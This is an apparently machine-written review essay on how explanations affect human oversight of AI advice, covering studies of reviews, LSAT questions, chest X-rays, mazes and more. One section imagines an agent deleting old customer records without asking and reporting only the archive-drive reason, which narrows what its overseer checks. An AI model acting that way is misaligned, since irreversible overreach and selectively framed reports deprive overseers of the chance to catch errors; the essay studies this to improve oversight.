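Rejecting a wrong suggestion often wasn't enough to get the right answer, either. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help rejected it a little over 40% of the time but gave the right answer only 14% of the time. People without AI got 29% of the same tasks right, so wrong suggestions roughly halved people's success, whether or not they came with a comparison.

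The choice of foil may explain why the comparison didn't help. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that the model of human choices rated highest. The predicted foil was the next most popular wrong exercise, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and presented the AI's as the better one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing foils that are better than the AI's answer. But a system that mistakes a wrong answer for the best one may be unable to pick a foil that would expose the mistake.

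The group that chose first had a better chance of seeing the right answer as the foil, because it could be their own. Earlier studies had found that making people answer before they see the AI's advice reduces overreliance. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they see or accept advice. Answering first made no difference in this experiment. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too persuasive, because they showed people exactly why their own choice was worse than the AI's. A contrastive explanation can still give the case for only one side, unlike a text that gives the case for and against an answer.

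Among people who had AI help, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had improved. With the predicted comparison, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. These results come from one short experiment with lay people, so the gains may not last or extend to experts.

### Delete, archive or ask

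A contrast directs attention to one difference, which may lead people to miss others. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, tested this with 340 adults. In their example, someone who asks why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people, while someone who asks why Alex ate the cake rather than other food will look for differences between foods. In the experiment, several kinds of pattern helped to predict the outcome, and the best predictions required more than one. Committing to one contrast made people less likely to discover the other patterns. The published summary doesn't give the size of this effect, so it could be small.

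An AI agent's report can narrow an overseer's attention in the same way. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder of old customer records. It reports that it deleted the folder rather than archiving it because the archive drive was full. The overseer confirms that the drive is full and approves the deletion without considering any alternative except archiving.

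| Question | Possible answer | What the overseer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Why delete the folder rather than archive it? | The archive drive was full. | Free space on the drive |
| Why delete it rather than ask first? | The agent had to ask only about protected folders, and nobody had marked this one. | The approval rule, and who marks folders |
| Why delete this folder rather than another? | Nobody had opened it for two years. | Whether the company still needs the records |

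All three answers can be true. If the law requires the company to keep the records for seven years, the deletion was a serious mistake, but the answer about the drive gives the overseer no reason to look into that. That answer might lead the company to buy a larger drive and leave the faulty approval rule in place. Whoever chooses the foil therefore determines what the overseer examines. Here the agent chose it, possibly without intending to mislead.

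Predicting what a person would have done might not solve the problem. If most administrators would have archived the folder, a system like the one in the exercise experiment could pick the same foil as the agent. Overseers would be safer writing down their own alternatives before reading the report. For actions that are hard to undo, the company could also require an answer to "why didn't you ask?" every time, or have the agent list the decisions it made without asking. Since any single question can hide other problems, the overseer should ask at least one more, although that takes time.

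An overseer can also test a contrastive answer. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, build on the idea that explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the agent deleted the folder because the archive drive was full, it would have archived the folder had there been room. The overseer can run the agent several times on a copy of the server with an empty archive drive. If the agent keeps deleting the folder, its stated reason probably didn't lead to the original deletion, even though the drive was full.

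## Reviews and law-school questions: explanations compared with a bare answer

The exercise experiment compared several kinds of explanation, but everyone who saw the AI's choice also saw reasons for it. To find out what explanations add, researchers also need a group that sees the answer without reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) included such a group, and its experiment shaped much of the later research.

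### The trouble with an AI that is much better than people

Earlier studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight such results and found that the AI alone would have done better than people with its help in all of them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone was 87% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 75% accurate.

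When the gap is that large, almost anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy. Telling them to trust the AI might have worked as well as an explanation. People in such a study also have few chances to correct the AI, because they probably get most of its hard cases wrong too. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

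### Beer, books and logic

Bansal and colleagues set the AI's accuracy close to that of people working alone. In two of their three tasks, participants decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered four-option logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People in pilot studies got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right without help. The researchers then picked 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 LSAT questions. The AI got 42 reviews of each kind (84%) and 13 LSAT questions (65%) right.

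They recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each group for each task.

| Group | What participants saw besides the review or question |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Answer only | The AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage |
| One-sided explanation | The same, with reasons for the AI's answer |
| Two-sided explanation | The same, with reasons for the AI's top two answers |
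| Adaptive explanation | Two-sided if the AI's confidence was low, otherwise one-sided |

For the reviews, the explanations were feature attributions, shown as highlighted words. An extra group saw adaptive explanations in which a researcher had picked the phrases. No method of the time could produce decent explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher shortened the book's explanation of each right answer and wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right. They earned money for every right answer. On the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

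In every group with AI help, people did better on average than both the AI and the people working alone. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw a one-sided explanation got 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any task, including those written by a person. Explanations did help in a 2026 experiment that also used LSAT questions.

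The averages combined two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw one-sided explanations did better than people who saw only its answer and confidence, but when it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. The evidence for this split is weaker because the researchers tested significance for overall accuracy, not for the split, but they had seen the same pattern in a pilot study.

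The exception was book reviews, where one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that a few obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

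The answer-only group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answers. For both kinds of review, the less confident half of the AI's answers contained seven of its eight mistakes. Participants could therefore tell from the percentages alone which reviews to read carefully, so the explanations had little to add. Explanations might have helped more without the confidence figures, but this experiment didn't test that.

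The adaptive explanations were supposed to make people doubt the AI when it was more likely to be wrong. They lowered agreement when the AI was unsure, but didn't improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half. A person who became more doubtful about all 25 would have had more right answers to reject than wrong ones.

People liked the explanations anyway. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But few seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers analyzed comments from 409 people, of whom 138 mentioned using the explanations but only 17 mentioned using them for checking.

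### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed the LSAT data and concluded that making people more skeptical would have helped very little, even if explanations make people accept more wrong advice.

Their method starts from the cases where a person and an AI would give different answers. Suppose there are 20 such cases, with the AI right in 10 and the person right in the other 10. Always following the AI gives 10 right answers, and so does always ignoring it. Someone who always knew which answer to follow would get all 20 right.

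Now suppose the person follows the AI on 12 of the questions, and it is right on seven of those. They keep their own answer on the other eight and are right on five, so they score 12. If they had chosen the best 12 questions on which to follow the AI, they would have followed it on all ten where it was right and only two where it was wrong, and scored 18.

Following the AI too often therefore costs two right answers (20 − 18), and following it on the wrong questions costs six (18 − 12). Guo and colleagues divide each number by the most that good teamwork could add, which is ten here (20 − 10):

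Reliance loss = (20 − 18) / 10 = 0.2

Discrimination loss = (18 − 12) / 10 = 0.6

In the real data, discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions, was much the larger of the two. Participants also followed the AI more often than they ideally should have, but this caused very little loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The large discrimination loss fits the finding of Berger and colleagues that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong.

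The size of the reliance loss depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In this experiment, missing one of the AI's errors counted against a participant as much as rejecting one of its right answers. Where missed errors are much worse, following the AI too often would do more harm, so an overseer may need both more suspicion and better evidence.

The ideal decision-maker also has some benefit of hindsight, because Guo and colleagues calculated its score from the experiment's own results. This makes the discrimination loss look larger, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation.

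They also point out that their ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it could work out everything relevant from the question and the AI's answer. On this view, explanations help only because real people have limited time and skill. An explanation of an LSAT answer has to help someone notice a flaw in an argument that they would otherwise miss.

### More than a hundred experiments

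One experiment with crowd workers can't show whether explanations help in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Both figures are corrected for small samples.

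Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

| | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

Who was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with its help. On fake hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% with its help, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is bad news for overseers whose AI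 systems are better than they are, since most of the evidence that people can correct an AI comes from tasks they do well themselves.

The analysis doesn't show that explanations have no effect. It compares experiments that differed in many ways besides their explanations, and it measures overall performance. If explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as on the beer reviews, the two effects could cancel out here too.

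In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, this time of generative AI, which writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI help again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

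This time, explanations were linked to a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). That might mean text written by newer models is more useful than highlighted words. But the researchers treat the link as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that matter more. The measures of performance also included speed and creativity. Even a real improvement could come entirely from people accepting more good advice, without catching a larger share of errors.

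### What readers think the model knows

The participants in Bansal's experiment saw the AI's confidence as a number. Chatbots usually provide only text, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers do this. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

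The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. For each, they measured how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence scored between 75% and 78% (a sensitivity, d′, of roughly 1), and the readers' estimates scored 59% or 60% (a d′ of roughly 0.3). The models' confidence carried useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident in the models.

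A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer texts made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Readers scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, which is not a meaningful difference.

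Matching the wording to the model's confidence worked better. Steyvers and colleagues tested versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they analyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, though, this didn't help people choose the right answers themselves. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

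### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Overseers have to admit that they don't know something before they ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit this. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that good advice would not explain any drop in "I don't know" answers.

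People in the AI groups could ask for advice on each question in the first four experiments, while in the last experiment the advice appeared automatically. Three of the experiments also had groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
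|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right alone. The advice also made people much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, the unpaid groups' average rating was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

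Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People with AI got more questions right, for example 14% instead of 7% in the last experiment, and asked for advice less often when it was optional. In two of the three experiments, payment also made them more willing to decline, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, where declining every time would have lost them nothing, paid participants with AI lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while those without it lost less than one cent.

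Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose chatbot is usually right may reasonably expect it to know the color of a football shirt. The researchers didn't test what happens when the advice is mostly good. Still, people with AI did better when money was at stake, even though the advice was no better, so some of them could evidently have been more careful when no money was at stake.

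These experiments compared advice with no advice. They didn't compare the same wrong answer with and without an explanation, so they can't show whether an explanation would have made people more or less willing to say "I don't know". The effect of length in Steyvers's experiment suggests that an explanation could make people even more confident, unless it contains something they can check.

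## Apartment prices and chest X-rays: showing people how a model works

Feature attributions, such as the highlighted words on Bansal's beer reviews, are supposed to show what a model based its answer on. If they show that it relied on something irrelevant, an overseer should trust the model less. Regulators have counted on this. The US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But people may not notice a fault even when the explanation shows it.

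### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Participants estimated what each apartment had sold for, with help from a simple model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. For some participants the model used all eight facts, and for others only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only the price it predicted. For nearly all the apartments, the predicted price was the same in every version.

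The short formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the short formula guessed the prediction most accurately. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than the others did, even though people would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

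The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignores the number of bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms add $700,000 to the price. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the predicted price. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who saw a formula did worst.

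Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. But people who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction might also have stuck too closely to their guess. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did. The fourth experiment dropped both the early estimates and the guessing, and the formula again made people worse at correcting the model. Some participants in that experiment saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

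This fits the idea that people had too much information to take in, but the experiments didn't measure what people paid attention to. The formula might also have made the high price seem justified, because anyone could see how the number of bathrooms led to it. In either case, an overseer who can predict a model's output may still fail to reject a bad output. The fourth experiment used only the short formula, which had made the model easiest to predict.

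The formula did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They saw that it gave bathrooms a very high weight, and they chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. They had time and were looking for a way to make the model fail, whereas participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

### Why do 38-year-olds earn so much?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each data scientist used one of two common tools. One was a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can look at the curves one at a time. The other was SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

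The researchers had prepared six problems for the data scientists to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 were suspicious of the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Two of the problems could be found with little help from the charts. One of these was whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today. The other four problems were in the data itself, and participants made only 11 of 44 possible discoveries of these.

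A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience then tested how much the content of the charts mattered. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the charts completely. But they were no more likely than the others to mention suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned toward putting the model into use.

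More experienced participants were less easily misled. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found a similar difference in attitude. Novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. Training may therefore prevent some misuse, though a cautious person can still miss the fault.

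### Heatmaps over the bones

In the apartment and income studies, people had to work out what a sensible model would look like. Clinicians looking at a chest X-ray already know which parts of it matter. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether that knowledge protects them in a randomized trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem, and saw each patient's test results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They did two cases alone and six with an AI model, which scored each disease from 0 to 100.

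The model was deliberately biased in three of those six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes three versions, and each clinician saw one. The first gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. The second gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of at least 30, and the third gave a high COPD score to every X-ray with a certain filter applied.

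When a score was above 50, about half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution shown as colors over the X-ray. With the model biased by age, the colors fell outside the lungs, on features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and was surprised that the heatmaps didn't stop people from relying on the model.

| Help from AI | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
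|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps raised accuracy by only 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. A clinician who saw that the model was relying on bones could have ignored its score and done about as well as without AI, recovering all 11.3 lost points. The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of that loss, and even the top of the interval is less than two-thirds of it.

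Without heatmaps, most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect if the clinicians accepted the biased model's high scores.

The trial was an online survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34), and each saw only three cases with a biased model. People who use the same software every day might eventually notice that it diagnoses every old patient with pneumonia, but they might also stop looking at the heatmaps.

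### Wrong advice about antidepressants and job applicants

An earlier study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), varied the type of explanation. It asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and a clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they chose. The clinicians were shown recommendations that they believed came from AI models, but the researchers had written them and made one in three wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had led to heart disease, which makes that drug less suitable.

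Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. With one, they scored as follows:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| An empty statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that influenced the model | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall. The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations with facts from the patient's history, and this was the only type of explanation for which the drop from 0.357 was statistically significant on its own. The difference between 0.262 and 0.298 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the facts made wrong advice more harmful. The safer conclusion is that the explanations did not protect people from wrong advice. Clinicians were also no less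 confident, on average, when they had wrong advice with facts from the history than when they worked alone. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 in both cases.

Knowing about AI didn't solve the problem. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But greater familiarity went with lower scores and higher confidence. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so anyone who rejected nearly all of them rejected a lot of good advice.

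The results were similar outside medicine. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which students and human resources staff decided whether job applicants met a list of criteria. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the résumés. Two experiments tested heatmaps that colored important words, and a third tested charts of how fully the applicant met each criterion. In the chart experiment, people without advice made the right decision 72% of the time. People with advice made the right decision 77% of the time when the advice was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the heatmaps nor the charts reduced overreliance on wrong advice.

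### When showing the evidence helps

Other studies have found that physicians do better with explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct advice about chest X-rays. Marks on some of the X-rays showed where the suggested condition was visible. Internal and emergency medicine physicians were 5.66% more accurate with the marks. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, though the marks seemed to help them more on one difficult case.

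Unlike Jabbour's heatmaps, these marks direct the reader to evidence for the diagnosis, which the reader can then judge. The marks may also just have made the advice more convincing. All the advice was right, so the study can't show how the marks would have affected readers' responses to wrong advice.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) found a benefit for radiologists too. They looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, was 83.8% in the group given explanations and 79.1% in the group given none. Both groups correctly identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain must have come from the X-rays without lesions, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations may have helped radiologists dismiss any false alarms the AI raised,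 but we can't tell from an average over all X-rays.

More recent results are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested explanations modeled on the way dermatologists reason about skin cancer. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Individually, 34 of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

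*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, or about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In another, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, got the best ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure how well people catch the model's errors.

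*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. So explanations can improve people's judgment of individual cases. The same review links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring.

### Heart sounds from a failing system

Overseers also need to notice when a system that used to work well has stopped doing so. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last stage, they also gave the physicians sounds and visual cues that didn't match. The physicians'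 accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

In the last stage the AI was always wrong, and the physicians overruled it more than half the time. Yet only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) remarked without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. Many of them must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the system had got worse.

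Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This form of cognitive forcing didn't improve their performance. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were so few physicians that this gap may be due to chance. But in the apartment experiments, the harm from seeing a formula disappeared when people made their own estimates first. Those people only had to notice an unusual number of bathrooms, which is much easier than interpreting a heart sound.

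Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

### Where the model should have looked

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not whether those were the right parts. To find a fault and act on it, the reader has to know what the colors mean, know which parts of the image are relevant, compare the two, and then decide to disregard the score. Jabbour suggested in the University of Michigan article that the first step, understanding what the explanation means, is already difficult for clinicians.

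The clinicians in her trial probably didn't lack the medical knowledge, since they know that pneumonia affects the lungs. Some may have glanced at the colors without making the comparison. Others may have assumed that the AI had found something in the bones that they couldn't see. People who believe that a model is better than they are can take its strange behavior as a sign of skill, as the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38 without knowing the reason seems to have done.

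A heatmap can also mislead when it highlights the relevant part of the image. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia, the heatmap will color the lung, just as it would for a correct diagnosis. Heatmaps can therefore expose only errors where the model used the wrong part of the image.

Readers may do better when the display includes a standard to compare the model with. The red warning about bathrooms did this crudely by telling people which feature of the apartment to think about. In the antidepressant study, the prescribing rules also provided a standard, and clinicians given wrong advice scored highest when they had those rules, although the differences between the explanations were not significant. The charts in the résumé study are a counterexample. They showed how well an applicant met each criterion, and people knew that a suitable applicant had to meet all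 of them in full, but they still had to search a two-page résumé to check whether the chart was right.

A hospital need not depend on clinicians to catch a fault as plain as the one in Jabbour's trial. Someone could mark the lungs on a set of X-rays and have a program measure how much of each heatmap falls outside them. A model that bases its diagnoses on bones would fail this test hundreds of times before any clinician used it. Even without such a program, a developer who looked through a hundred heatmaps in a row would be much more likely to see the pattern than a clinician who sees three while diagnosing patients.

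## Mazes and logic puzzles: when an explanation makes an error easier to find

Using a heatmap to catch a biased model takes effort, and a clinician can finish the case without checking. Researchers disagree about why people so often skip the check and accept a wrong answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice about effort rather than a fixed bias. On their account, people weigh the work of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain by checking, perhaps without noticing that they do so, and often settle for the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely use an automatic reply for an important e-mail to their boss. On the fixed-bias account, people mostly think fast and by rules of thumb, so they stick to the first answer they see and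 take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

If people accept wrong answers because of a fixed bias, they should do so about as often whether checking is easy or hard, and whether a right answer earns a lot or a little. If they are choosing whether to check, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or a right answer earns more.

### Finding the way out

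Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes that had one starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error without solving the maze.

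The first experiment had 340 participants and used small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and large (50 by 50) mazes. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Drawing the AI's path made no clear difference on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes. On large mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. In a small maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can follow the AI's path, so the path saves them little work.

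The second experiment gave some people the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path drawn. They did about as badly as people with no explanation, so in this task, a useless explanation didn't seem to make people trust the AI more.

A small follow-up tested how far overreliance could fall. The path shown to 15 people turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. People will evidently reject an answer they know is wrong. But a program that can color the illegal part of a path has already found the error and could withhold the answer, while overseers need help mainly with errors that no program can mark.

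People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was larger. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and those offered 50 cents accepted fewer of the wrong ones. The fifth measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits, and the offer changed after each choice until it settled on a price. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

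These results favor the effort account, because overreliance changed with how much effort checking took and with the reward for being right. They don't rule out bias, and Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude only that overreliance is at least partly a choice. The mazes were also an ideal case, because every explanation was complete and every wrong answer came with a visible fault, neither of which is guaranteed with real models. The participants were crowd workers with little at stake, and some enjoyed the mazes.

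The researchers suggest that effort also explains why Bansal's explanations didn't help. The reviews may have been so easy that highlighted words saved no work, while the LSAT explanations may have been too complicated to make checking easier. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Explanations that work like proofs

Fok and Weld (2023) claim more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the path through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate, a solution that is hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find a way to color the points of a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed coloring only means looking at each connection once.

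Whether an explanation works as a certificate depends on the question as well as the format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

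To support the claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five where the explanations did, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they had come out, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, two of the five successes involved interactive text about multiple-choice questions, which is much less like a proof than a path through a maze is.

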